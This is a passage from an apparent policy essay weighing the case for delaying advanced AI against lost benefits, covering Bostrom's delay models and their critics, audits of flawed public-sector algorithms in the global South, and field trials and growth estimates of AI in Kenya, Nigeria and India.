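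Companies will adopt AI too quickly if they don't pay for all the damage they cause. Acemoglu and Lensman show that applying the same rule to every industry can help but generally isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that they favor both a tax on machine learning and limits on its use in particular sectors. A government could follow this advice by letting farmers use AI forecasts today while keeping AI agents out of power station control rooms.

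Gans (2024) objects that the case for delay depends on how people learn. If they discover harms mostly by using AI, slow adoption also slows learning, and a country that waits for evidence may be waiting for something only use can produce. This argument is good when people can undo their mistakes, as when a school stops paying for a tutoring program it finds useless. It is much weaker for catastrophic risk, because no one would be left to learn from extinction. Near misses fall between these cases. The attack on Hugging Face taught people a lot about AI agents and did little damage, but no one can count on the next incident doing as little.

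### What a year's delay has to achieve

Most of these models require a guess at how long people might live in a world with superintelligence. A simpler calculation counts deaths instead.

**One percentage point of risk against years of delay.** With 8.2 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. Suppose each year of delay means 5 million deaths that AI would have prevented. The cut then saves as many lives as 16.4 years of delay would lose (82 / 5).

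The figure of 5 million is an assumption, equal to about 8% of the world's deaths in a year. If each year of delay meant only 1 million more deaths, the same cut in risk would be worth a delay of 82 years. If AI would otherwise have prevented every death in the world from the first day, the cut would still be worth a delay of about 16 months.

By the same calculation, a one-year delay that causes 5 million deaths must reduce the risk by at least 0.06 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,640, to save more people than it kills. Someone who shares Christiano's view of the danger will think almost any competent slowdown could do that. But if the total risk is only 0.01%, no such delay could, because removing the risk entirely would save only 820,000 lives on average.

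Counting deaths treats every death as an equal loss, although a person who dies during a delay may have had less time left than the average victim of extinction. It also leaves out everyone not yet born. Both choices make delay look worse than it is, while leaving out lost income and learning makes it look better. But the calculation lets people see exactly where they disagree. They don't have to decide whether anybody will live to 1,400, but they do need to estimate how many deaths a year's delay would cause and how much safer it would make AI.

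### Consent, preferences and people not yet born

Bostrom's paper provoked some angry replies. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds it shocking that Bostrom never asks whether people would consent, and considers this the paper's main omission. A surgeon who thinks an operation is a patient's best chance still needs the patient's consent. Häggström grants that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but he would settle for a solid majority of the world's population.

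The objection applies to more than one paper. Jones has a "social planner" decide whether to use AI, according to notes on one of his lectures (Markus' Academy, 2023). Economists do this so routinely that few would think to defend it. Imagining a planner is a harmless way to work out which option is best for people, but the result does not entitle a company in San Francisco to choose that option for them. Nor does it entitle anyone to impose a restriction on them, as Dar's complaint about gatekeeping shows, although people would survive a restriction and could overturn it later.

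Häggström also doubts that the models describe what people want. He thinks the average person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, but Bostrom's model supports his suspicion. In the version where each extra year is worth less than the one before, doubling a person's remaining life makes it 1.67 times as good, ignoring discounting. A person with those preferences would accept up to a 40% chance of dying immediately in exchange for twice as many years. Bostrom took the preferences from studies of ordinary lifespans, which may be a poor guide to how people feel about living for centuries.

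Other critics focused on the gamble's risk of killing everyone at once. One LessWrong reader compared two deals. The first has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of letting everyone live for 1,400 years. The second is certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Bostrom's simplest model treats the deals as equal, yet almost everyone would find the second one monstrous. Anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should think the first is even worse, because it will probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

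Bostrom answered that killing people might be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the numbers match, and that the second deal would leave people with very unequal lives. Both differences are real, but the first is about who does the killing, and it matters little if a company knowingly launches a system that it expects to kill everyone. The comparison is a strong objection to treating a high break-even risk as permission to proceed. It matters less at a risk of 1% or 2%, because people already accept comparable risks for themselves in surgery, though not on behalf of the whole world.

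The omission of future generations drew the most criticism, partly because Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" makes the best-known case for counting them. He replied that he had studied that view in earlier papers, that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that philosophers often work out what a single view implies before combining it with others. He also said that governments put little weight on people who might live thousands of years from now. A critic answered that the models assume not minding if humanity dies out, which is very different from caring less about future people. The critic is right. Most politicians would surely call it a disaster if everyone became infertile, even if everybody alive lived happily to the end.

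Even if one accepts Bostrom's optimism about medicine, a little concern for future generations makes his short delays much longer. One reader recalculated them for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. These people would still expect to live another 1,008 years, instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

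Following the model would not postpone launch forever. If it favors waiting three years today, it will favor waiting two years next year, because the risk will be lower by then. One reader worried that it would favor a three-year wait again each year, but that could happen only if safety research stalled or people kept changing their minds.

Finally, Häggström charges that Bostrom can defend a reckless recommendation by calling it only a calculation. This is partly fair. Bostrom states the paper's limits clearly and repeated them to his critics, but he also writes without qualification that surgery is the right analogy for superintelligence. He offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a practical upshot, and a minister is more likely to remember that slogan than the paper's limits.

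Several readers thought the models included too few possible outcomes. Powerful people might control a superintelligence and use it to keep everyone else in servitude forever, which could be worse than death. Including this outcome would lower the break-even risk, and the people with the least power today would have the most to fear from it.

The models also mostly assume that only superintelligence could greatly extend life. Bostrom tests a case where another medical breakthrough arrives before the launch and cuts death rates just as far. In one scenario, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the initial risk is 50%, and from 6.3 years to 18 if it is 80%. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and one reader complained that this was the most important number missing from the paper. Less dangerous kinds of AI might help produce such a breakthrough. People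 lose less by waiting for superintelligence if they can get more of AI's medical benefits without it.

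## The view that being included can also do harm

In most models of delay, AI benefits everyone it reaches unless it kills them. Researchers in Africa and Latin America point out that AI already reaches people there and that some of it makes their lives worse. They think a government that fears being left behind may accept almost any AI on almost any terms. Some other critics say this fear mainly helps companies sell AI, and others say strict safety rules would lead more people to use it.

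### Joining in a hurry

Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, find this attitude across much of the continent. They read 35 speeches and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with 13 national AI strategies. Every strategy strongly emphasised development. Safety got less attention, mostly for problems that people can already see, such as disinformation and biased software. They blame this on a "catch-up imperative" and warn of lock-in, where a government that has built its services around particular infrastructure and standards will find them hard to replace.

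This is decent evidence of what governments talk about, although the authors graded the documents by their own judgement. It doesn't show that any government signed a worse contract because it feared falling behind. The talk has also changed since the paper came out in July, and by September some African governments were complaining at the UN about dependence or signing the appeal for control of frontier models.

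A single system shows the harm more clearly. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe their organisation's audit of software that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country, which they are not free to name. Each month, the software gives local childhood offices a list of the children who seem most at risk. The auditors found four serious faults:

- The software predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates children from their families, because that was the easiest of five candidate measures to predict. Many children suffer serious abuse without ever entering one.
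- Its advertised score was 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But it missed 27% of the children whom the authorities did separate.
- It scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its training data contained nobody of that age.
- Scores rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, so it worked largely as a detector of poverty.

About 3 in every 1,000 children enter such a programme, and the software flags the 50 in every 1,000 with the highest scores. Those 50 include about two of the three, so the software misses about one. A caseworker who has heard only about the 0.94 figure could easily assume that an unflagged child is safe. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

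A government was using AI on these children, so they had not been excluded from it, but they could neither refuse it nor check it. Demands for a chance to use AI, build it or help write its rules can all overlook the people it is used on.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of such systems in the global South over the past decade, compared with 234 known public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. They attribute this more to funding than to haste, since no major funder of these systems requires independent evaluation as a condition of its support. They run an auditing organisation, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they cite 13 lighter assessments in Africa and Asia that each found problems the developers could act on. In Uganda, for example, the developers of a tool that estimates coffee yields could cheaply balance the numbers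 of men and women in its training data before releasing it.

The child-welfare model is far from the frontier, so a cap on large training runs would not affect it. The people it harms need inspectors and a right of appeal, whatever happens to frontier models.

### Tools made for somebody else

Some imported tools work less well in the countries that adopt them. When researchers tested commercial face recognition and speech transcription services in India, those that did well on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces and voices, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) attributes this to a dependence that compels countries to adopt systems designed for very different societies.

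A tool can also fail part of the population it was built for. Hospitals in Brazil use a program called Robot Laura to warn staff when a patient is deteriorating. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were right for 68% of the men it flagged but only 39% of the women, and it was more likely to miss a woman in danger than a man.

These failures are a stronger reason to test tools locally before buying them than to slow frontier AI. Newer general-purpose models usually handle more languages than older ones, so a long delay could leave speakers of smaller languages with worse tools for longer. But new models aren't enough on their own, because somebody also has to collect text and speech in those languages. One of the 13 assessments covered a Kenyan project that does this.

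### Who owns the machines and who does the work

Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, argues in *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"* (2024) that the UN AI Advisory Body paid too little attention to where data centres are, whose laws apply to them and who controls them. He thinks its final report gave less prominence to the concentration of power than the earlier draft did, and barely considered redistribution. He borrows the philosopher G. A. Cohen's idea that some sacrifices are so small that the rich can't reasonably refuse them, and others so large that the poor can't reasonably demand them. Timcke sees a wide gap between these two levels of sacrifice in AI.

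The advisory body did recommend a global fund for AI, which partly answers him. But such a fund could pay for training and computing time in Malawi without giving anyone there control over the machines.

Ownership matters because a supplier can raise its prices or withdraw its service, as Anthropic did when it cut off Chinese-owned firms. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) calls the activities of Chinese and American companies in Africa, including Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in data centres, "something of a digital land grab". Building data centres locally may not help much if the chips and models still come from abroad. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) repeats a warning that products sold as "sovereign AI" can hide continued dependence on American firms.

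Some restrictions can also create dependence. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that rules based on computing thresholds keep local developers out and force poorer countries to rent foreign services. Few African developers today train models using anything close to 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a ceiling at that level would mostly affect them in the future. Caps on chip imports could affect them sooner. The fear of dependence therefore supports Dar's complaint about gatekeeping at least as much as it undermines it.

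Many people in poorer countries already take part in AI by preparing its training data, for example by labelling images. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) identifies 17 firms that organise this work across 43 African countries, mainly for North American and European clients. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) reports that workers in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela keep foreign business hours and have to work in English, and that the trade benefits from economic hardship. The African workers object to their conditions, not to the work itself, so keeping AI companies out would take away their income without giving them the better conditions they asked for.

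Lost outsourcing jobs are a different kind of harm. More than 1.5 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs. If an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with an AI agent, the workers lose their jobs whether or not the Philippines has adopted AI. Refusing AI at home would not protect them, and might deprive them of other work. Slower progress at the frontier might give them more time to find new jobs. This is one of the few cases in which people in a poorer country could gain economically from a slowdown, and estimates of what a restriction would cost should include that gain.

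### Who gains from the fear of missing out

James Manyika, who co-chaired the UN AI Advisory Body, is a senior executive at Google. Google's policy agenda page, *Unlocking AI's potential*, opens with the advisory body's sentence about missed uses, in the earlier version that attributes them to "an excess of caution". The advisory body had dropped that phrase by its final report. The definition in that report would have suited Google less well as an opening, because the company wants light rules.

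Google made the argument a month before the UN's interim report. In *An opportunity agenda for AI*, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, asked governments for "pro-innovation legal frameworks", free movement of data across borders, and wider use of AI in public services and small businesses (Walker, 2023). He also asked for safeguards and a shared international resource for researchers. But Google sells cloud computing and AI, so it would profit from much of his list.

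Google makes a similar case to rich countries. ITPro's *Google says UK needs policy step change to embrace its AI potential* reports that the company has told Britain it risks being left behind without concerted government action. Because the argument works equally well for Britain and Malawi, it can't depend much on poverty.

Civil society groups, including Access Now and Privacy International, raised the same suspicion about the UN's first AI resolution. In a statement that Article 19 published in 2024, they welcomed the resolution but warned of "self-interested boosters". They thought the resolution relied on AI to meet development goals when the real barriers were a lack of political will and cooperation.

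None of this makes the claim false, since a diagnostic tool that would save lives in Malawi would save them even if Google profited. Manyika was also only one of many members, grew up in Zimbabwe, and signed the 2023 statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. If he was trying to promote a slogan for his employer, he had little success, because its best phrase was dropped within a year.

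Governments also make the argument themselves. They ask for technology transfer and national models, which Google would be unlikely to suggest, rather than the cheap subscriptions they would ask for if they were merely repeating a sales pitch.

When an organisation has an interest in how AI is regulated, that is a reason to check the numbers it cites. iAfrica reports that in a survey Google publicised, 65% of South Africans were more excited about AI than concerned. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that no more than three in ten people were mainly excited in any of the 25 countries it covered, including South Africa. Its respondents could say they were equally excited and concerned, which probably explains part of the gap. Advocates of caution deserve the same scrutiny, since auditors make money from audits and a leading AI company may benefit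 from limits that keep out newcomers.

### Do people use what they trust?

Iluobe and Selvan call the trade-off between safety and innovation "largely artificial". One common argument for this view is that trust drives adoption. In *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, Jones (2026) reports that researchers at the communications firm Edelman make this claim. If they are right, a good safety rule could spread AI's benefits rather than delay them.

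*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the question, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries. KPMG, a consulting firm, partly funded it. On average, 83% of people said that assurances such as accuracy checks, human override or independent review would make them more willing to trust an AI system. The strongest predictor of trust was the combined belief that existing laws make AI safe and that the organisations using it will act in the public interest. This had a weight of 0.62 in the statistical model, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks.

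That is far from proof that rules increase use. The model predicts whether people accept AI in society, which they can do without using it, and the researchers say that it can't establish causes. For example, people who like a company may both trust its products and assume that the law is adequate.

Changes over time don't fit the theory well either. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67% in the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed before, while trust in AI fell in most of them. In Brazil, the share of people who worried about AI rose from half to 75%. People evidently use tools they don't fully trust if they're useful enough.

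The link between regulation and use is just as weak. Singapore had unusually broad AI rules at the time and the highest use of any advanced economy, at 73%. The Netherlands, where the European Union's AI law was being phased in, had the lowest use of all, at 43%. India was still debating its legislation and tied with Nigeria for the highest use overall, at 92%.

In the survey's emerging economies, 57% of people trusted AI, against 39% in advanced ones, and 80% used it at least every few months, against 58%. Read literally, this means that poorer countries have already overtaken richer ones. But the survey reached only people who were online, and half of the whole sample had been to university. Face-to-face surveys from 2025 give a very different picture:

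| Country | Use AI at least every few months (online survey) | Awareness of AI (face-to-face surveys) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 92% | Fewer than half had heard even a little about it |
| Nigeria | 92% | 17% had heard a lot about it |
| South Africa | More than 80% | 37% had never heard of it |

The Indian and Nigerian awareness figures come from Poushter and colleagues. The South African figure comes from The Conversation's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025), which reports a national survey of more than 3,000 people. Some people may use a chatbot without calling it AI, but that can't plausibly explain a gap this wide.

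People who have never heard of AI can hardly distrust it, but distrust does matter in the United States, where most people have heard of it. In a Pew Research Center survey (2026), 76% of American adults who never use chatbots gave as a reason that they didn't trust the answers to be accurate. In Africa the obstacles are more basic. Afrobarometer's *Digital divide in Africa closing but participation in digitalised economy still uneven* (2025) lists a lack of devices, reliable electricity, internet access and skills. Microsoft's *Africa's AI moment will be decided by depth, not novelty* puts access first and skills second, and reports that South Africa was the only African country where adoption exceeded 20% at the end of 2025. Microsoft has a commercial interest in selling that access, but Caribou, which interviewed young Africans, also found that cost and access were obstacles.

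So distrust is probably not the main thing limiting AI use in poorer countries today. It may matter more once people have phones and electricity, and it may already matter to hospitals and ministries, which these surveys don't cover. South Africans in the national survey wanted limits on AI that cares for patients without supervision. More trust isn't always good, either, since caseworkers using the child-welfare software needed to trust it less.

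Whether a rule encourages adoption also depends on what it covers. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon won't help a nurse in Kano find out whether it understands Hausa. Rules on accuracy, privacy and compensation might reassure her, but those are ordinary product rules, and a government can adopt them without restricting frontier AI. Limits on frontier AI could help adoption mainly by preventing a disaster that would turn people against the technology. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations, including ones that had run safely for decades.

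### What is left of the left-behind argument

None of these objections refutes the claim that people lose something when useful AI reaches them late. But the trust argument does show that not every safety rule comes at the expense of inclusion. Meeting a requirement that a hospital program work for young women takes developers some time and money, but a program that fails these women would do them little good. A ceiling on training is different because it could delay a model that works.

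Delaying the child-welfare software by two years would probably have done those children little harm, and might have helped some of them. An estimate of lost benefits should therefore include only tools that work for the people concerned, minus the harm they do. Because access on bad terms can do harm, governments also have reason to ask for more than access, including the right to test a system, publish the results and change suppliers.

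A health minister in Kenya could accept all of this, distrust Google entirely, and still object to a restriction that kept a proven diagnostic tool out of her clinics. The strength of her objection would depend on the evidence that the tool works, and trials of AI tools have so far found uneven gains.

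## How large the gains at stake are

The best evidence for that minister comes from her own capital. From April to July 2025, researchers tested an AI aid for clinicians in and around Nairobi, in one of the few randomised trials of a large language model in ordinary clinics in a poorer country. Others have studied AI tutoring in Nigeria, AI advice for small businesses in Kenya and AI weather forecasts in India:

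| Programme | AI used | Did health, learning or income improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice for clinicians, Kenya | GPT-4o | Health: no clear change, though notes and treatment plans improved |
| After-school tutoring, Nigeria | Microsoft Copilot, running GPT-4 | Learning: yes, test scores rose |
| Advice for small businesses, Kenya | GPT-4 | Income: no clear change on average, and weaker firms did worse |
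| Monsoon forecasts, India | Specialised weather models | Income: unknown, though the forecasts were accurate |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024, so these results concern models that are now well behind the frontier.

### Better notes, but not clearly better health

Kenya has few doctors. Clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of its primary care, often with no senior colleague to ask. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes automatically during the visit and suggest corrections. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports that an earlier version worked only on request and that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

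*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 52 officers to use an AI decision support tool and 51 to work without it. The trial followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others.

This looks slightly worse for the AI, but the two groups drew on different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. Adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI. The plausible range is from 13 fewer to one more, so the tool may have had no effect. The trial is good evidence against a large short-term benefit in clinics like these, but it can't rule out a small one.

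Intermediate measures did improve. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that they approved of the treatment plan were 1.7 times as high with the tool. Korom and colleagues had found similar improvements in about 40,000 visits to the same network, with 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Several things may explain why better decisions on paper didn't clearly make patients healthier. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so there was little to improve in two weeks. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them automatic reminders, so a worse clinic might gain more. The officers also often disregarded the advice. Experts looked at 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed only 20% and ignored 23%. The tool made no detectable difference to how often officers gave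 antibiotics for fever, diagnosed high blood pressure or spotted malnourished children.

Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The 4 cents doesn't include computers, software or training, but a tool this cheap could be worth having even if its health benefits are small.

The tool may also help a few patients a lot. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that it had led her to refer a boy to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and put him on medication. "That child would have just gone home," she said. The trial found no clear average benefit, but if its best estimate is right, the tool prevents a treatment failure in about one patient in 200, so a clinician could easily remember such a case.

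The possible gains are much larger than the measured ones. In poorer countries, about 60% of the deaths that health care could have prevented, roughly 5 million a year, are among people who had already reached a clinic or hospital. A tool that reliably improved clinicians' decisions could therefore save many lives, though nobody has shown that AI Consult does.

### Six weeks of tutoring

The evidence on learning is more encouraging. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues tested an after-school programme in public secondary schools in Edo State, Nigeria. According to Vota (2025), in *Generative AI Now Proven to Advance Learning Outcomes in Nigeria*, about 800 first-year senior secondary students took part in mid-2024. Those randomly chosen for the programme practised English with Microsoft Copilot for six weeks, guided by a teacher.

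Students in the programme then scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the others on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. That gain would move an average student up about 12 places in a class of 100. But the programme gave them an unusual chance to learn digital skills and AI, and on English alone the gain was 0.23 standard deviations. They also did better in their ordinary end-of-year exams, so they had probably learned more than how to use a chatbot.

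The comparison students had no after-school programme, so some of the gain may come from the extra lessons and the teacher's attention. The experiment can't separate these effects from the AI's. Six weeks is also too short to show whether the gains last.

The World Bank's *People-centered AI in education* equates the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of typical schooling. This implies that a typical school year adds only 0.16 to 0.21 standard deviations, so the comparison reflects how little students usually learn in a year as well as how much they learned from the programme. Where schools are this weak, even a moderately good tutor would be valuable, and a restriction that took it away would be a real loss to students.

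### Advice, forecasts and incomes

In a five-month experiment, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a business adviser built on GPT-4. Their paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, detected no average effect on revenue or profit. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found that the adviser made businesses that had been doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

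Owners of stronger and weaker businesses asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed. A chatbot might suggest that a shopkeeper cut her prices, advertise more and find a new supplier, but she has to know which of these suits her shop. An owner who is already struggling may choose badly. Wider access to the chatbot would have made the weaker businesses poorer, at least over the five months studied.

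AI seems to work better in narrower jobs. AI assistance made customer-support agents in the Philippines 15% more productive on average, according to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), and in some occupations the least experienced workers gain most. An agent needs less judgement to use a suggested reply than a business owner needs to use a business plan. But higher productivity doesn't guarantee higher pay, and the employer may hire fewer agents.

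Better weather forecasts are one narrow gain from AI. Much of Indian farming depends on a single four-month rainy season, and a farmer who plants too early can lose the seed. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes a test of how well six AI weather models predicted when the monsoon would reach particular places, a problem forecasters had struggled with for at least 150 years. In 2025 the Indian government and the University of Chicago combined the best models with historical records and sent forecasts to 38 million farmers by text message. The forecasts correctly predicted a 20-day pause in the monsoon's advance, according to Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*.

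Accurate forecasts help only if farmers act on them. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* describes an earlier study in about 250 villages, where farmers who received a local forecast changed their decisions. The 2025 messages therefore plausibly raised incomes, though nobody yet knows by how much. If each farmer gained only $10, the total would be $380 million. These forecasts come from specialised weather models, so a limit on frontier AI need not affect them.

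### How economists turn jobs into growth

Field trials can't show what AI would do to a whole economy, so economists use models. The best-known study of the gap between rich and poor countries is by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They start with an assumed gain in American productivity and scale it for every other region by three things:

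- **Exposure** is the share of jobs whose tasks overlap heavily with what AI can do. It is about 60% in advanced economies, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries, where many people farm or do manual work.
- **Preparedness** is a score from 0 to 1 for digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.
- **Access** is 1 if a country can get the chips, data and models it needs, and lower if it can't.

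The productivity gain in a region is

American gain × access × (exposure × preparedness) / (American exposure × American preparedness).

In construction and most services, for example, low-income countries have an exposure of 0.47 and a preparedness of 0.35, which multiply to 0.16. The American figures are 0.67 and 0.77, which multiply to 0.52. With full access, the productivity gain in low-income countries is therefore about 32% of the American one (0.16 / 0.52). If access falls to 0.5, it is 16%.

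Cerutti and colleagues put these gains into a model of world trade, investment and government policy. Because nobody knows how large the American gain will be, they use an optimistic and a cautious figure. These are their estimates of how much higher output would be after ten years than without AI, if every country had full access:

| Region | Optimistic | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
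| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Other emerging economies, mostly in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Low-income countries gain half as much from AI as the United States does, even when nobody restricts their access to it. Raising each country's preparedness to that of the best-prepared country in its group narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

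Cerutti and colleagues also model something close to the gatekeeping that Pakistan complained about. They suppose that export restrictions cut access to 0.5 in all emerging and low-income countries except China. Under the optimistic figures, output in those countries is about one percentage point lower on average than it would be without the restrictions, while rich countries are barely affected. But the 0.5 is an assumption and wasn't derived from an actual rule such as the chip caps of January 2025.

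These numbers are modest. If a delay pushed the whole optimistic path back by one year, people in low-income countries would lose about 2.7% of one year's income, or ten days' worth. In the cautious case, they would lose about three days' worth. Ten days' income matters a great deal to a family that spends most of its money on food, but it is far smaller than the transformation that many speakers at the UN described.

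Percentages can also mislead. Suppose a woman in a low-income country earns $1,000 a year and an American earns $85,000. Under the optimistic figures, she gains $27 a year and the American about $4,600. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to people each time their income doubles, her gain is worth half as much as the American's. If it is worth a quarter as much with each doubling, her gain is worth more than 40 times as much as the American's. Jones's models used both assumptions, so the same forecast can support opposite conclusions about whether poorer people have more at stake.

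### Why the estimates differ tenfold

The figure for American productivity drives all these results, and economists disagree about it enormously. Cerutti and colleagues compare two estimates that use the same method, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both multiply the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up by the share of those tasks where using it would pay, and then by the saving in labour costs:

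| Assumption | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those where AI would pay | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The totals also reflect labour's share of all costs, about 57%. Aghion and Bunel's figures are higher by factors of 3, 2.2 and 1.5, which multiply to an almost tenfold gap. Both sets of assumptions date from 2024 or earlier, when AI could do much less than it can now, so the share of tasks it can affect has surely grown. The share where using AI is profitable may have grown more slowly, because it depends on prices and on how fast companies reorganise.

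The gains are also more doubtful for poorer countries. The World Bank notes that most studies cover the United States or other rich countries, and that the few on poorer countries generally find much smaller gains. Even the low estimates of poorer countries' exposure to AI may be too high. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) uses skills surveys to compare people in the same occupations, and finds that workers in developing countries do far fewer of the analytical tasks that AI is best at. For example, an accountant in a small Nigerian firm may spend much of the day on paperwork that an accountant in London never has to do.

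However, exposure counts only jobs that already exist. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. AI therefore has fewer doctors' jobs to speed up there, which lowers the formula's estimate of the gain. But patients without a doctor may have the most to gain from a good medical AI. If it saved a child's life, national output would also barely change. The growth models are reasonable estimates of how much AI could add to income over a decade, but poor evidence of how much it could improve health.

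### Is AI already widening the gap?

In December 2025 the UN Development Programme warned that AI could start a "Next Great Divergence", in which inequality between countries rises again after a long decline. According to its report *The Next Great Divergence*, AI had reached 1.2 billion users in three years. Nearly 70% of them lived in developing countries, but those countries have more than 80% of the world's people, so people there were still less likely to use AI than people elsewhere. In some rich economies two in three people used AI, compared with close to 5% in many low-income countries.

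UNDP warns only that inequality could grow if governments do little. Philippe Schellekens, its chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, is cautious about prediction. He opens his presentation *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) with a reminder that Thomas Edison expected films to replace books in schools.

In the IMF paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) estimate that the time AI already saves is worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. They used records of how people in different countries used Anthropic's AI between January 2025 and February 2026. In developing countries, nearly all the value comes from a small group of professionals, while in rich countries it is spread much more widely.

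The $2.7 trillion is the cost of the labour saved, not the value of extra output. If a lawyer finishes an hour early and goes home, she is better off, but her firm produces no more. The records also come from one company, which doesn't serve China and whose users may not be typical. Still, the concentration among professionals suggests that a restriction on today's general-purpose AI would at first hurt office workers in Nairobi far more than farmers in western Kenya.

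Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, find that poorer countries could lose before they gain. In their model, richer Asian economies adopt AI first and immediately grow faster. Poorer ones adopt later and meanwhile face a higher cost of capital, so a factory owner in Cambodia, for example, might pay more for a loan before benefiting from AI. The divergence is temporary but may last a long time. If this is right, slower adoption in rich countries would postpone some of both the harm and the benefit to poorer ones.

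A country's ability to use AI may matter more than how early it gets it. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) studies how countries move between levels of productivity. Countries at the lowest level can expect to move up in about 25 years on average if their human capital (roughly, education and skills) is above a certain threshold, and in about 65 years if it is below.

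A two-year wait for a better model looks short compared with a difference of 40 years. But the finding is a correlation, and whatever makes a country good at educating people may also make it productive in other ways. Imam and Temple also leave open the possibility that AI will make it cheaper to learn and to adopt new methods. AI could then help the countries that are now stuck, and they would lose more from a delay. The tutoring results from Edo slightly support this possibility, while the losses among weaker Kenyan businesses weigh slightly against it.

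### Gains that depend on future models

Nearly everything so far concerns existing AI, which a limit on new models need not take away. Such a limit puts at risk the gains from using a better model for the same job and from discoveries that only a more capable AI would make.

None of the trials measured how much a better model would add. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better and regard their own result as a snapshot of one version. They are surely right that models will improve, but a better model helps only where the old one's mistakes were limiting the benefits. In Nairobi, most of the serious warnings were already sound, and officers often didn't act on them. In the Kenyan business experiment, owners had trouble choosing among the suggestions. A newer model might reduce these problems by explaining itself more convincingly or getting to know the business. Still, a model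 twice as capable would not necessarily do patients twice as much good.

Scientific discoveries could bring far larger gains. According to Dickinson's *AI explained*, an account of the UN scientific panel's report, AI has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and sped up work on drugs and vaccines. Knowing a protein's structure helps chemists look for a drug, but does not by itself cure anyone.

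Most growth estimates leave faster science out and assume that AI improves productivity once, over about a decade. The World Bank sets out three scenarios in which AI raises productivity growth throughout 2026 to 2039. The last column compounds its figures:

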